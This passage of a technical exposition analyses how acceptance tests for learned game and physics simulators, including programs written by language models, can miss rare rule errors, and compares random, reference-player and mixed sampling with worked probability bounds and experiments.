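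He then had the faulty player play 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function, and it lost all of them. When both players had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws. The play cost is therefore 0.5. This value is exact because there are only eight cases (four ways to deal the two types and two ways to seat the players), and in each one the player with the faulty function guesses wrong and its opponent guesses right.

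Since both r and κ are known exactly here, the expected harm for a test of 2,000 games follows from the formula alone:

| Rounds | Chance that a random game reaches the final round | Chance that the test misses the error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.614 | 0.307 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.970 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.998 | 0.499 |

With four more rounds, the same test goes from almost certainly catching the error to almost certainly missing it. The belief function was written by hand to fail this way, so the result proves that a model can pass the test and still lose every game, but it is not evidence that a language model would make this particular mistake.

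### Where random testing was enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for the failure in ordinary games and did not find it. He had two small OpenAI models write programs for 6×6 tic-tac-toe, army5x5a and Trike from the complete rules and 40 random games, with five seeds for each combination. For each accepted program, he then measured the gap between its accuracy on random games and its accuracy on the states its own planner visited in 20 games.

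| Game | Language model | Programs that passed | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 tic-tac-toe | GPT-5.4-mini | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 6×6 tic-tac-toe | GPT-5-nano | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| army5x5a | GPT-5.4-mini | 4 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| army5x5a | GPT-5-nano | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| Trike | GPT-5.4-mini | 4 of 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trike | GPT-5-nano | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

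Twenty-three of the 30 programs passed the test, and they were as accurate on the planner's states as on random ones, apart from a tiny difference in army5x5a. When only the recorded games were supplied, without the written rules, two of five programs for 6×6 tic-tac-toe passed, again with equal accuracy on both kinds of state, and every program for army5x5a and Trike failed.

The strongest case for random testing is that a language model given the complete rules mostly makes mistakes in things that happen all the time, such as how a piece moves or how the program encodes a move as a number. Random games expose these mistakes quickly. The errors they miss in army5x5a come from a rule that nobody gave the language model, and a careful developer might not have omitted it.

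The row of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the gap is an average over states. The same kind of average also showed no gap for the models without the tiebreak, which went on to lose. Twenty games could easily contain no example of a rule that decides one skilled game in fifty. The table therefore shows that the accepted programs had no widespread errors in the larger games, but they may have had a rare one.

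Results for two smaller games are firmer. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared an accepted program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect a planner. The program did list legal moves in 880 finished positions, but a planner never looks up moves after the game is over. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting, a player can face only 12 situations. He calculated that the probability of 80 random games missing any of them is at most 0.28 percent. The Kuhn poker programs also matched the true rules at play, with a win rate of 0.470 for both the programs and the control.

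He also considers Connect Four safe. The rarest of its strong rules decides 12 percent of random games, so a test of forty random games would miss it only 0.6 percent of the time. With five games the miss probability rises to 53 percent, so a test that small would be unreliable even in Connect Four if the written rules left that rule out.

### Drawing more random games

A larger random test solves this problem in army5x5a. Random games average 32 moves, so 117 games take fewer than 4,000 moves, and a thousand games would have about a seven-in-a-trillion chance of missing the tiebreak. Random games need no search or language model, so anyone who can run the true game has little reason to stop at five or forty games.

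Random testing is also feasible for Beacon with eight rounds, because the 196,000 games it needs last only two moves each. But each extra round divides r by four, so ten rounds need about 3 million games and twenty need about 3 trillion, even though the planner reaches the final round every time.

A random test also misses errors more often as a simulated environment gains dimensions. In *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice*, Aguilar Martín (2026) placed a large reward inside a spherical shell that stops anything that touches it. Each added dimension cut the chance that a random run touches the shell to about 41 percent of its previous value, so the test must be about 2.4 times as large to keep the same miss probability. In up to six dimensions, a planner that didn't know about the shell did about as poorly as random actions, with a play cost of about 1.0. In these simulators, the play cost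 is the lost return divided by the difference in return between planning with the true dynamics and acting at random.

The developer also doesn't know r, and more computing doesn't solve that problem. The figure of 117 games comes from knowing which rule was missing and counting how often it came up. Someone testing an unfamiliar model can only pick N and conclude that any remaining error appears in fewer than about 3/N of random games. Those games don't show whether skilled players often reach the error.

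For some errors r is zero, so no number of random games will reveal them. In the same paper, Aguilar Martín describes a closed ring that stops any vehicle entering it. A model that treats the whole disc as solid is wrong about the space inside the ring, but no vehicle starting outside can get there. The model passes every test, and a planner using it makes the same choices as one using the true dynamics, so the error is harmless.

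But an error that the test never examines can be harmful. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. He asked a language model for a program without telling it which square was hidden. The program scored 1.000 on transitions but gave the right observations only 2 percent of the time. The test compared full board states and never called the observation function, so running more games would not have exposed the error. The remedy is to test that function too, as Lehrach and colleagues do.

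### When cost and probability can be multiplied

The harm formula treats the play cost as one fixed number. That is correct for a hand-written model, which stays the same whatever games the test draws. A language model writes a different program for each sample, though, and the programs that pass may differ systematically from those that fail. In his paper on simulators, Aguilar Martín therefore defines the harm as an average over everything the procedure might produce. Let X be the play cost of the program and G the event that it passes. Counting a rejected program as zero, the expected harm is

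D = E[X | G] · P(G),

where E[X | G] is the average play cost of the accepted programs. This is always true. The simpler product E[X] · P(G), which uses the average cost of all programs, is correct only if cost and acceptance are uncorrelated, because

D = E[X] · P(G) + Cov(X, 1_G).

Here 1_G equals 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Suppose half the programs lack a minor rule, would do 0.1 of harm if used, and always pass. The other half are badly broken, would do 0.4 of harm if used, and always fail. The average of these harms is 0.25 and the pass rate is 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.125. The true expected harm is 0.05, because only the programs with the minor error pass.

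In the cart experiments, a model without the wall has a play cost of about 1.03, but the average was 0.508 across 61 accepted programs that a language model wrote from a description without the wall. In about half of the samples, a random run had hit the wall, and the language model had usually added it to the program. Multiplying 1.03 by the share of programs that pass would treat those corrected programs as if they still lacked the wall.

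### A second, independent sample

Testing a program on the games that shaped it also weakens the guarantee. A clean pass on N random games excludes errors in more than 3/N of such games only if the program was finished before anyone drew them. Otherwise, the guarantee must cover every program that the language model might have fitted to the sample. For programs of up to ℓ bits, Aguilar Martín derives a limit of ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + 3)/N. For a program of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, this limit excludes nothing until N passes about 7,000. Drawing new games after the program is finished restores the limit of 3/N.

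A second sample also lowers the chance of missing a rule. Let the language model write its program from N_tr training games, and let the developer then test it on N_g new ones. The training games all miss the rule with probability (1 − r)^N_tr. Assume that the program then lacks the rule, and that the new test rejects such a program exactly when one of its games triggers the rule. The new games miss it with probability (1 − r)^N_g, whatever happened in training, because the developer drew them independently. The probability that a faulty program gets through both stages is therefore

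(1 − r)^N_tr · (1 − r)^N_g = (1 − r)^(N_tr + N_g).

For the army5x5a tiebreak, adding 40 new test games to the 40 training games reduces the miss probability from 36 to 13 percent. The exponent depends only on the total number of games, so moving games from training to testing does not change this probability but gives the language model fewer examples.

A language model may also see the rule in its training games and still fail to write it into the program. If the program is tested only on new games, it passes with probability (1 − r)^N_g. Requiring it to pass on both samples prevents this, because it would fail on the training games that contain the rule.

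Aguilar Martín tested 1,034 programs from his simulator experiments on the second sample. Of the 650 that had scored 1.0 on their own training runs, 40 programs, or about one in sixteen, failed on the 40 new runs. Thirty-nine of these failed only where the program had a wall, stop or patch wrong. For the cart with the wall at 8 units, the formula predicts that both samples will miss the wall 39.9 percent of the time. Both missed it in 10 of 40 cases, or 25 percent (interval 14.2 to 40.2 percent), so the prediction is just inside that range.

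The second sample also missed some mistakes. Four programs for a simulated pendulum contained the real stop and an invented one on the opposite side, where their training runs had never gone. Three of them passed the 40 new runs and then another 100, because no run happened to reach the invented stop. The fourth failed only because its new runs reached it. Aguilar Martín found the mistake in the other three by comparing each program with the true pendulum over a grid of positions, speeds and actions.

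## Whose play defines the region: the informed player or the misled one

The grid exposed the invented pendulum stop because it covered states that no test run had entered. A grid works for a pendulum, where only the angle, speed and action vary, but most games have far too many states for one. A test that relies on play must take its states from some player, and different players reach different states.

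A chess player who sees that a knight guards a square will consider moving the queen there and decide against it, while a player who overlooks the knight may make the move and lose the queen. In this section, the informed player is the reference player, a planner that searches with the true rules, and the misled player is the same planner with a faulty learned model. An acceptance test could sample three kinds of states, each of which exposes different errors. Played states are those the informed player enters in real games. Considered states are those it queries while searching, including in the lines it rejects. Misled states are those the misled player enters because its model predicts something good there.

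### Play cost and the chance of a query

Considered states come with a guarantee. Let E be the set of questions that the learned model answers differently from the true rules, and let q(E) be the probability that the planner asks at least one of them during a game. Aguilar Martín proves that

play cost ≤ q(E).

The proof compares two plays of the same game, one where the planner uses the true rules as its model and one where it uses the learned model. Everything else is identical, including the random numbers that the planner and its opponent use.

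1. Until the planner asks a question in E, both models give it the same answers. Its choices depend only on those answers and the random numbers, so it makes the same moves in both games and the opponent makes the same replies.
2. If the planner never asks a question in E, the two games end the same way and add nothing to the play cost.
3. If it does ask one, the results may differ, but by no more than one point, the gap between a win and a loss.
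4. Such games make up a share q(E) of all games, so the average difference is at most q(E).

The planner makes its first query in E at the same point in both games, so the informed player and the misled player have the same q(E), and a tester can estimate it by watching either of them search. Their searches differ only after that query.

The proof requires the models to agree exactly outside E. If they differ slightly everywhere, that can change which plan scores highest, and the two games can then diverge without any large error.

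The bound guarantees a small play cost only when q(E) is small. For the army5x5a tiebreak, Aguilar Martín compares the play cost of 0.091 with the 27.5 percent of skilled games that reach the cap, and finds the bound satisfied. But the true q(E) is probably close to 1, because the planner finishes each of its simulations with random moves. Random games end on the tiebreak 2.53 percent of the time, so about 15 of the 600 simulations before the first move should end on it too. If these playouts behave like whole random games, the chance that none does is around 2 in 10 million. The bound then allows any loss. The planner also runs into the missing rule many times before it makes a move, while a test of forty random games often never reaches it. The error stays hidden because nobody compares the simulated games with the referee.

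### A wall that only the misled player hits

The cart shows how far apart played states and misled states can be. It starts at rest within 0.5 units of the centre and runs for 80 steps. It earns up to 0.3 per step once it is about 6 units to the left, and up to 1 per step about 12 units to the right. A wall on the right blocks the way to the larger reward, so the cart should go left. Before every step, the planner tries 200 action sequences in its model, each 40 steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one.

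Aguilar Martín ran 20 episodes at each of seven wall positions. The informed player went left, never touched the wall, and earned about 17.8 at every position. The misled player, whose model left out the wall, drove right and hit the wall in all 20 episodes at every position. It then stayed there until the episode ended, because each time it replanned, its model predicted that the cart would pass through. With the wall at 8 units, it earned 0.02.

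The informed player's planner did try sequences that reach the wall. With the wall at 8, roughly 15 of the 200 sequences it tries at the start would pass that point in a model without a wall. The true rules stop the cart there, so those sequences earn little. Aguilar Martín checked every plan that the informed player chose in these episodes. None went further right than 0.344 units, and every sequence that reached the wall scored at least 5.25 points below the chosen one.

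He repeated the experiment with a pendulum that has a hard stop at some angle. A small reward lies on one side and a larger one behind the stop. The misled player again hit the stop in every episode.

| Obstacle | Random runs that hit it | Misled player's episodes that hit it | Play cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, wall at 2 units | 31.7% | 20 of 20 | 1.03 |
| Cart, wall at 8 units | 1.1% | 20 of 20 | 1.03 |
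| Cart, wall at 10 units | 0.24% | 20 of 20 | 0.98 |
| Pendulum, stop at 0.8 radians | 28.8% | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum, stop at 1.4 radians | 2.0% | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum, stop at 2.0 radians | 0.07% | 20 of 20 | 0.94 |

A play cost above 1 means that the misled player did worse than random actions on average. But the misled player beat the random one in 86 of 100 cart episodes, and a few lucky random runs that drifted to the left reward raised the random average. The evidence that the misled player does worse than the informed player is much stronger. With the wall at 8, the misled player's loss was 98 percent of the maximum that the query bound allows.

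A test built only from the informed player's runs would probably miss the wall. This is an inference from where the planner went, not a test result. Twenty runs without a contact aren't enough to show it, because the contact rate could still be as high as 16 percent, and at that rate 40 runs would almost certainly include one. The stronger evidence is that every plan the informed player followed kept well away from the wall. Forty random runs almost never miss the wall at 4 units, so replacing them with informed runs would probably make a reliable test useless.

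### Where random runs do give a guarantee

Random runs can certify part of a smooth model. Aguilar Martín divided the states and actions available to the cart after its first step into 36 cells and measured how often random runs enter each one. With 40 runs, the chance that at least one cell stays empty is about 1 percent. Two points in the same cell are at most 0.363 apart, so if no cell is empty, every point in the region lies within 0.363 of a tested transition.

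Let L again be a Lipschitz constant that holds for both the model and the true motion. Between the checked transition and any nearby point, each can drift by at most 0.363 · L, so the error at that point is at most

0.01 + 2L · 0.363,

where 0.01 is the test's tolerance. For a model as smooth as the cart's ordinary motion, L is 1.27 and the error is at most 0.93. The wall produces an error of 4.2, and a model would need an L above 5.77 to hide an error that large in this region. The guarantee holds with at least 95 percent confidence.

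Aguilar Martín then counted how many of the planner's queries fall in a box around the certified region. Of the misled player's roughly 1.3 million queries, 1.9 percent did, compared with 2.3 percent of the informed player's. The guarantee is sound, but it covers states near the start, and both players search mostly among states that the cart could reach only later. The guarantee also could not apply at the wall, because no finite L holds across a jump.

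### A rule said to decide half of skilled games

The claim that the army5x5a tiebreak decides about half of skilled games is hard to reconcile with another figure from Aguilar Martín. Candidates without the tiebreak were equally accurate on states from the informed player's games and states from random games (a difference of 0.000).

The one-half figure is measured over games and the accuracy figure over states, but this explains only part of the conflict. Skilled games last 52 moves on average. If half of them ended on the tiebreak and the candidate got the final position wrong each time, it would be wrong on about one state in 104, and the difference in accuracy would be about 0.010. For that difference to round to 0.000, fewer than about 3 percent of the informed player's games could end that way.

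Both figures could be correct if the accuracy measure left out finished positions, but then it would not measure anything about the tiebreak. If it included them, the one-half figure is too high for games between two informed players, who tend to stay level on pieces.

Games between an informed player and a misled one may go differently. The misled player's model scores every capped game as a draw, so the player has no reason to avoid falling a piece behind as the cap approaches. More of these games should therefore end with unequal piece counts. This is also an inference, but it would explain how a rule that rarely comes into play between informed players can lower a misled player's score by nine points in a hundred. One candidate was 1.6 percentage points less accurate on the states its own planner visited than on random games, which fits this explanation, although other mistakes in its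 code could have caused the drop.

### A ring that nobody can enter

In the closed-ring simulator, the error is in a region no player can reach. Aguilar Martín placed a small reward near the vehicle's start and a large one 12 units away. A ring with an inner radius of 3.5 and an outer radius of 5 surrounds the large reward. Any step that would land in the ring leaves the vehicle where it was and resets its speed to zero.

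The vehicle moves at most 1 unit per step, so it can't jump across the ring, which is 1.5 units thick. Its planner uses the same speed limit when it tries out sequences of actions, so its imagined runs can't cross the ring either. The model that treats the whole disc as solid is wrong only about the interior, which those runs never reach, so q(E) is zero and, by the query bound, the error is harmless.

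Aguilar Martín then cut a channel through the ring, either facing the vehicle's start or on the far side. He compared the solid-disc model with one that omits the ring, using 16 episodes for each entry below and 400 random runs for each channel.

| Channel | Random runs that get inside | Play cost, disc treated as solid | Play cost, ring left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 radians wide, facing the start | 0.75% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
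| 1.2 radians wide, facing the start | 1.25% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 or 1.2 radians wide, on the far side | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Opening the near side makes the solid-disc model's error more harmful and the missing-ring error nearly harmless. The informed player can now send the vehicle through the channel, so a planner using the solid-disc model gives up a reward it could reach that way. The planner using the model without a ring previously drove into the barrier, but the straight path to the large reward is now open.

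A channel on the far side of the ring doesn't change these results, but only because the players in the experiment don't use it. Aguilar Martín wrote a fixed steering program that knows where the 1.2-radian channel is, and it entered the ring in all 100 of its episodes, while random actions never did in 100 attempts. The solid-disc model would therefore lead to worse play than a better informed player's. Whether the error is out of reach depends on the geometry when the ring is closed, and on the reference player's skill when there is a hidden channel.

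Another version kept the ring closed but made it thinner on the side facing the start. A fast vehicle can jump a thin enough section. With a section 0.4 units thick, none of 30,000 random runs got inside, and the solid-disc model made no mistake in 320,000 sampled transitions. The planner using that model never touched the ring in 16 episodes, yet the model's play cost was still 0.50. The informed player's search includes fast runs that jump the thin section, and the solid-disc model predicts that all of them stop. Neither the random runs nor the misled player's own path reveals this error.

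### Longer search can make a plan worse

The cart's planner ended up at the wall because it chose the plan with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction was wrong. A planner that compares many plans tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Reinforcement learning researchers call this model exploitation.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in neural world models that predict future images in a compressed form. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. Most of their tests use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, they ran the plan in the real simulator. The planner planned only once per problem and could not correct the plan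 while it was running.

On a task where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded in 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30, and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. The planner had solved 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

This happens because the planner selects sequences with low predicted cost. A sequence can have a low predicted cost because it works or because the model underestimates its cost, and more rounds give the planner more chances to find an underestimated one. On this task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

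The effect varied widely across the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, and in two of those it failed on none. The two-room task is also an unfavourable case, because some position labels in the model's training data disagreed with the images and the failing plans exploited that.

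Searching less can also protect a planner. Aguilar Martín gave the same wall-less cart model to a CEM planner that used only 64 sequences and five rounds. It never touched the wall, and its play cost was exactly zero at every wall position he tried. With the wall at 8, only 18 of the 1.28 million sequences it considered at the start crossed the wall, so it almost never came across the false reward. On the pendulum its play cost was also close to zero, but even with the true rules it earned only about 15 to 16 points, against 20 for the original planner. It avoided the false reward partly by searching less widely, which may also make it miss real rewards. A longer CEM search might find the cart's false reward, but this is a guess.

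The behavior of Aguilar Martín's original planner also depends on how it draws its action sequences. If it picks a fresh random action for every step, the actions mostly cancel out and no sequence gets far from the start. The informed and misled players then behave identically, even though one of the models is wrong. The states the misled player reaches therefore depend on both the model and the planner, and a candidate model that passes with one planner may fail with another.

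### Letting the candidate steer the test

These results suggest testing a candidate by letting its own planner play in the true environment and comparing each prediction with what happens. For the cart, one run would probably be enough, because the misled player hit the wall in every episode. A random test needs about 262 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding the wall at 8 units. Tian and colleagues use a test of this kind, executing the planner's own plans in the simulator, and suggest that about 50 problems are enough.

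Play by misled candidates also reaches the army5x5a tiebreak. Aguilar Martín let candidates that lacked the tiebreak rule play against themselves, checked the recorded moves against the true game, and added them to a collection before generating the next candidate. Over three rounds, the collection contained 3, then 5, then 11 transitions involving the tiebreak, and no candidate scored 1.0 on it.

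The weakness is that a planner avoids states its model underrates. The solid-disc model keeps its vehicle away from the open channel, so the test never checks the channel. The invented pendulum stop would also go unchecked if it blocked a reward. The test reveals an invented obstacle only when the planner can't avoid it. When Aguilar Martín started the vehicle inside the ring, the solid-disc model predicted that it would freeze, but the real vehicle moved at every step.

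A little algebra shows why both players matter. Let V be the return that a way of playing really earns and V̂ the return that the learned model predicts for it. Write π* for the informed player's policy and π̂ for the misled player's. Adding and subtracting the two predictions gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

If the misled player finds the best policy in its own model, then V̂(π̂) is at least as large as V̂(π*), and the middle bracket is zero or negative. Leaving it out gives

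V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The loss is at most the amount by which the model underrates informed play plus the amount by which it overrates the misled player's play, so the loss is zero if the model is correct in every state that either policy enters. The cart's loss comes entirely from overrating, since the model is correct about the way left. The loss for the solid disc with an open channel comes entirely from underrating. Testing the model on the candidate's games checks for overrating, and testing it on the informed player's games checks for underrating.

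That conclusion requires a planner that finds the best policy in its model. Real planners search imperfectly, so an error in a line of play that neither player follows can still change which plan the planner chooses. The query bound covers this case, but it may be so loose that it allows any loss, as in army5x5a.

The choice of opponent also affects whether play exposes an error. When the tic-tac-toe program that lacks one diagonal plays against itself, neither side tries to complete that diagonal, so the error comes up only by accident. An opponent that searches the true rules will try to complete the diagonal whenever the program leaves it open.

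For Beacon, Aguilar Martín takes test states from random games and a game by a reference player, and also searches directly for a state where the candidate is wrong. He does not use the candidate's own play to choose states, because the test could then miss its errors. The test still reaches the error in Beacon, because the informed player always gets to the final round, where the error is. For the cart, the same precaution would exclude the only player that reliably drives into the wall.

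## Sampling from a reference player's games

The test that exposed the error in Beacon took one game from a reference player and the rest from random play. Aguilar Martín also proves a guarantee for tests that mix the two sources in any proportion. To run such a test, a developer needs the true game, a planner that can search it, and a finished candidate.

### The procedure

Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of test games that come from the reference player. Let δ, usually 0.05, be the risk the developer will accept of passing a candidate that is worse than the test's bound. The test then runs as follows.

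1. Finish the candidate and freeze its code.
2. Choose N, λ and δ.
3. Draw N new games. For each one, pick the reference player with probability λ and random play otherwise, and let that player move for both sides in the true game.
4. At every position, call each of the candidate's functions and compare its answer with the referee's.
5. Reject the candidate on any mismatch, and accept it if all N games are clean.

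In a game with hidden information, step 4 includes the functions that give each player's observations and the hidden states that fit them.

A strict comparison can reject a harmless candidate. In Kuhn poker, GPT-5.4-mini's program stored the second player's card in a different slot of the observation than the referee did, so every observation for that player counted as a mismatch, even though the program played as well as the true rules. A tester should settle such conventions before the test, because relaxing the comparison afterwards so that one candidate passes undermines the guarantee.

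A developer who repairs a failed candidate needs new games to test the new version. Each version could pass by luck, so a developer who expects to test up to k versions can keep the overall risk at δ by testing each one at δ/k. For 20 versions and δ = 0.05, this doubles the number of games per version, because ln(k/δ) = ln(400) is about 6 and ln(1/δ) = ln(20) is about 3.

### What a clean test guarantees

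Let E be the set of positions where the candidate gives a wrong answer, and assume that the comparison detects the error whenever a test game enters E. A game from the mixture enters E with probability

μ_mix(E) = λ · μ_ref(E) + (1 − λ) · μ_random(E),

where μ_ref(E) is the reach probability for games between reference players. Suppose μ_mix(E) is greater than some number ε. Then all N games avoid E with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting ε = ln(1/δ)/N makes this equal to δ. With confidence 1 − δ, a candidate that passes therefore satisfies

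μ_mix(E) ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

The reference player's part of the mixture, λ · μ_ref(E), cannot be larger than the whole, so dividing by λ gives

μ_ref(E) ≤ ln(1/δ) / (λN).

At 95 percent confidence these limits are about 3/N and 3/(λN). The same argument limits μ_random(E) to 3/((1 − λ)N).

The 95 percent confidence level means that a candidate whose errors appear in more than 3/(λN) of reference games will pass at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that an accepted candidate is good can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how many bad candidates the developer submits.

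A tester can also fix in advance how many games each player plays, instead of choosing the player at random for each game. The λN reference games alone then give the same bound for the reference player. A fixed split is never more likely to miss an error than a random one, because (1 − x)^λ · (1 − y)^(1−λ) is at most 1 − λx − (1 − λ)y for any two reach probabilities x and y.

### Two poker games

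Without reference games, the only general way to turn a guarantee for random play into one for skilled play is to multiply the error bound by b^d, the largest possible reach ratio. Aguilar Martín calculated the resulting bounds for the belief functions of Kuhn and Leduc poker. The last row shows the guarantee that the mixed test would give with λ = 1/2.

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
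| Test games, N | 80 | 8,000 |
| Choices b and moves d | 2 and 3 | 3 and 8 |
| Random games that meet an undetected error, at most | 3.7% | 0.037% |
| Factor b^d | 8 | 6,561 |
| Resulting limit for any skilled player | 30% | 246% |
| Limit for the reference player with a half-and-half test | 7.5% | 0.075% |

For Leduc, 8,000 random games give a limit of 246 percent, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100 percent. Drawing half of the 8,000 games from the reference player instead lowers the limit to 3.0/(0.5 × 8,000) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one reference game in 1,300. A purely random test would need roughly 26 million games to reach that limit because of the factor of 6,561.

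These limits come from the formula; Aguilar Martín did not play the 8,000 mixed games. The reference games would make the guarantee much stronger, but they might not find any new errors in Leduc, where random games already cover nearly all the situations that matter in equilibrium play.

For a belief function, the guarantee also limits the loss in play. Before each move, the planner calls this function on the real game's observations and searches from the hidden states it returns. If the belief function is the only faulty part and the reference player is the same planner with the true rules, the argument behind the query bound shows that the candidate can change the result of at most 0.075 percent of games against it.

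The same limit does not hold for an error in the rules of movement, because the planner also queries the model about positions that never occur in play. In the cart experiment, for example, the informed player never touches the wall, so a model that omits the wall would pass a check on a clean set of that player's games.

### One reference game in Beacon

Beacon's faulty belief function, which is wrong only in the final round, passed all 8,156 checks in a test of 2,000 random games. Aguilar Martín then replaced one of those games with a game by the reference player, which used 100 simulations and two guesses at the hidden state per move. In this second test, the function failed 4 of 8,190 checks and was rejected.

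The four mismatches come from the two guesses at the end of the game. The test checks both players' beliefs before each guess, and all four beliefs were wrong. The second test had 34 more checks because the reference game ran to the end.

The function still answered 99.95 percent of the checks correctly, so a test with a pass mark of 99.9 percent would have accepted it even when using the reference game. The strict rule in step 5 is therefore as important as the choice of player.

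One game was enough because the reference player always reaches the final round. If the player entered the faulty region only with probability p, the miss formula would apply with p in place of r. For a 95 percent chance of detection, a test would then need 5 reference games if p is 1/2, 29 if p is 1/10, and 299 if p is 1/100.

Aguilar Martín knew where the error was, so the experiment confirms that the mixed test works when the reference player reliably reaches the error. It doesn't show how often reference players do. A single game can be enough to reject a candidate, but never to accept one. If the one reference game had been clean, the formula would have given a useless limit of 3/1, or 300 percent. Reducing the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean reference games.

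In army5x5a, p is uncertain. Aguilar Martín states that half of the reference games ended on the missing tiebreak, in which case five games would be enough, but his accuracy figures suggest a share of 3 percent or less. At 2 percent, the test would need 149 reference games, compared with 117 random games. The skilled games he added to the training data included the tiebreak, so reference games can expose this error, but that doesn't show that they expose it faster than random games.

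### Choosing where the games come from

A test can draw on more than two sources. If source i supplies a share λᵢ of the games, its limit is 3/(λᵢN), so each new source loosens the limits for the others unless the test grows. The evidence for the different options is uneven:

| Source of test games | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Random play and a reference player | Tested on Beacon, with a hand-written error |
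| The candidate's own planner | Its games reached the errors in the cart and army5x5a experiments; untested as part of a mixture |
| Reference players of several strengths | Proposed only |
| A reference player that sometimes deviates | Proposed only; a related method exists for training |
| Recorded human games | Proposed only |

If the reference player supplies half the games (λ = 1/2), both limits are 6/N, twice the limit for a source that supplied all N games. With λ = 0.9, the limit for the reference player falls to 3.3/N, but the limit for random play rises to 30/N. An even split is therefore a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know where the errors are. The available compute may limit the number of reference games, but the developer can then add many random games, which take little compute.

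Sampling games from players of several strengths can add positions that games between strong players rarely reach. In army5x5a, a match between a strong and a weak player should reach the tiebreak with unequal pieces more often than a match between equals, because the weaker player is likely to fall behind. Weak players also get into lost positions that a strong player avoids, but the strong player may have to win from the other side of such a position when its opponent plays badly.

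**Deliberate deviations.** Good tic-tac-toe players always draw against each other, so a program that omits one diagonal from its winning lines would pass every reference game. A single random move at the right moment could leave that diagonal open for the reference player to complete, exposing the error. Entirely random play also exposes this error easily, but in a long game it may never reach the positions where a single mistake matters.

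Deviations weaken the guarantee for normal play if they can occur in every game. Suppose the reference player replaces each move with a random one with probability α. It then plays any particular game of m moves with at least (1 − α)^m times its usual probability, so μ_ref(E) is at most the measured limit divided by (1 − α)^m. For α = 0.02 and 100 moves, this factor is 0.13, which makes the limit about 7.5 times higher. A tester can avoid this by confining the deviations to a separate share of the games.

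*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a similar idea for training neural models. One method alters the actions and states in expert recordings and trains the model on the result. Another runs the planner's plans in the true simulator and trains on the corrected trajectories. Both methods improve the model before the test, but testing it still requires new games.

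Recorded human games show how people play, and using them requires no search. But they don't exist for a newly invented game, and they may follow slightly different rules from the referee's. The formula also assumes independent games, while a few keen players may supply most of a collection and repeat the same openings. Taking one game per player would reduce this problem.

Aguilar Martín leaves the candidate's own planner out of the Beacon test. But making it one share of a mixture doesn't affect the other shares, and it reaches errors that attract the planner, like the missing wall.

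Including the reference player's games in the sample gives a limit on the loss in play. Suppose a third of the games come from the reference player, a third from the candidate's planner playing against the reference player, and a third from random play, with a lost game scored as 0 and a won game as 1. For both the reference player and the planner, the model's prediction of the average result can be wrong by at most the chance that the player's games meet an error. If the planner finds the best policy in its model, the loss is at most the sum of these two prediction errors, as the previous section showed. After N clean games, that sum is at most 3 · ln(1/δ)/N, or about 9/N, so 900 clean games would limit the loss to 1 percent. Real planners don't always find the best policy, so for them this limit is a guide and not a proof.

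Agents for ARC-AGI-3 already check their models against their own plans while they play, but the coding agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* can also act in the game without that check, so a formal test would have to record every action. *Tycho* notes that finding a successful route inside the program shows only that the route is consistent with the program. The real environment may still respond differently on transitions that the agent hasn't observed.

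A tester can also let a trusted player run for a while in the learned model and compare the outcome with reality, instead of checking one prediction at a time from true positions as above. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) did this with a control policy for a four-legged robot. The comparison was better than eight-step prediction error at ranking 19 fine-tuned simulators by the quality of the policies they produced. However, the paper warns that the comparison may only measure how far each simulator has moved from the one in which the trusted policy was trained. The comparison is also meant for choosing between simulators, whereas the mixed test is meant for deciding whether to accept one.

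### Testing by expected use

Software engineers have long chosen test cases according to how people will use a program. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls a numerical description of that use an operational profile. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone system that forwards calls. Answered voice calls without a pager make up 18 percent of its operations, unanswered ones 17 percent and fax calls 15 percent. Tests follow the same proportions, so the most-used operations get the most testing.

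Software reliability testing uses the same statistical argument as sampling from games. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be drawn with the probability that it occurs in real operation. A run of tests without failure then puts an upper bound on the failure rate in use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target for the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which was to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. If the tests are independent, 99 percent confidence in meeting that target takes ln(100)/10⁻⁴, or about 46,000, demands without a failure.

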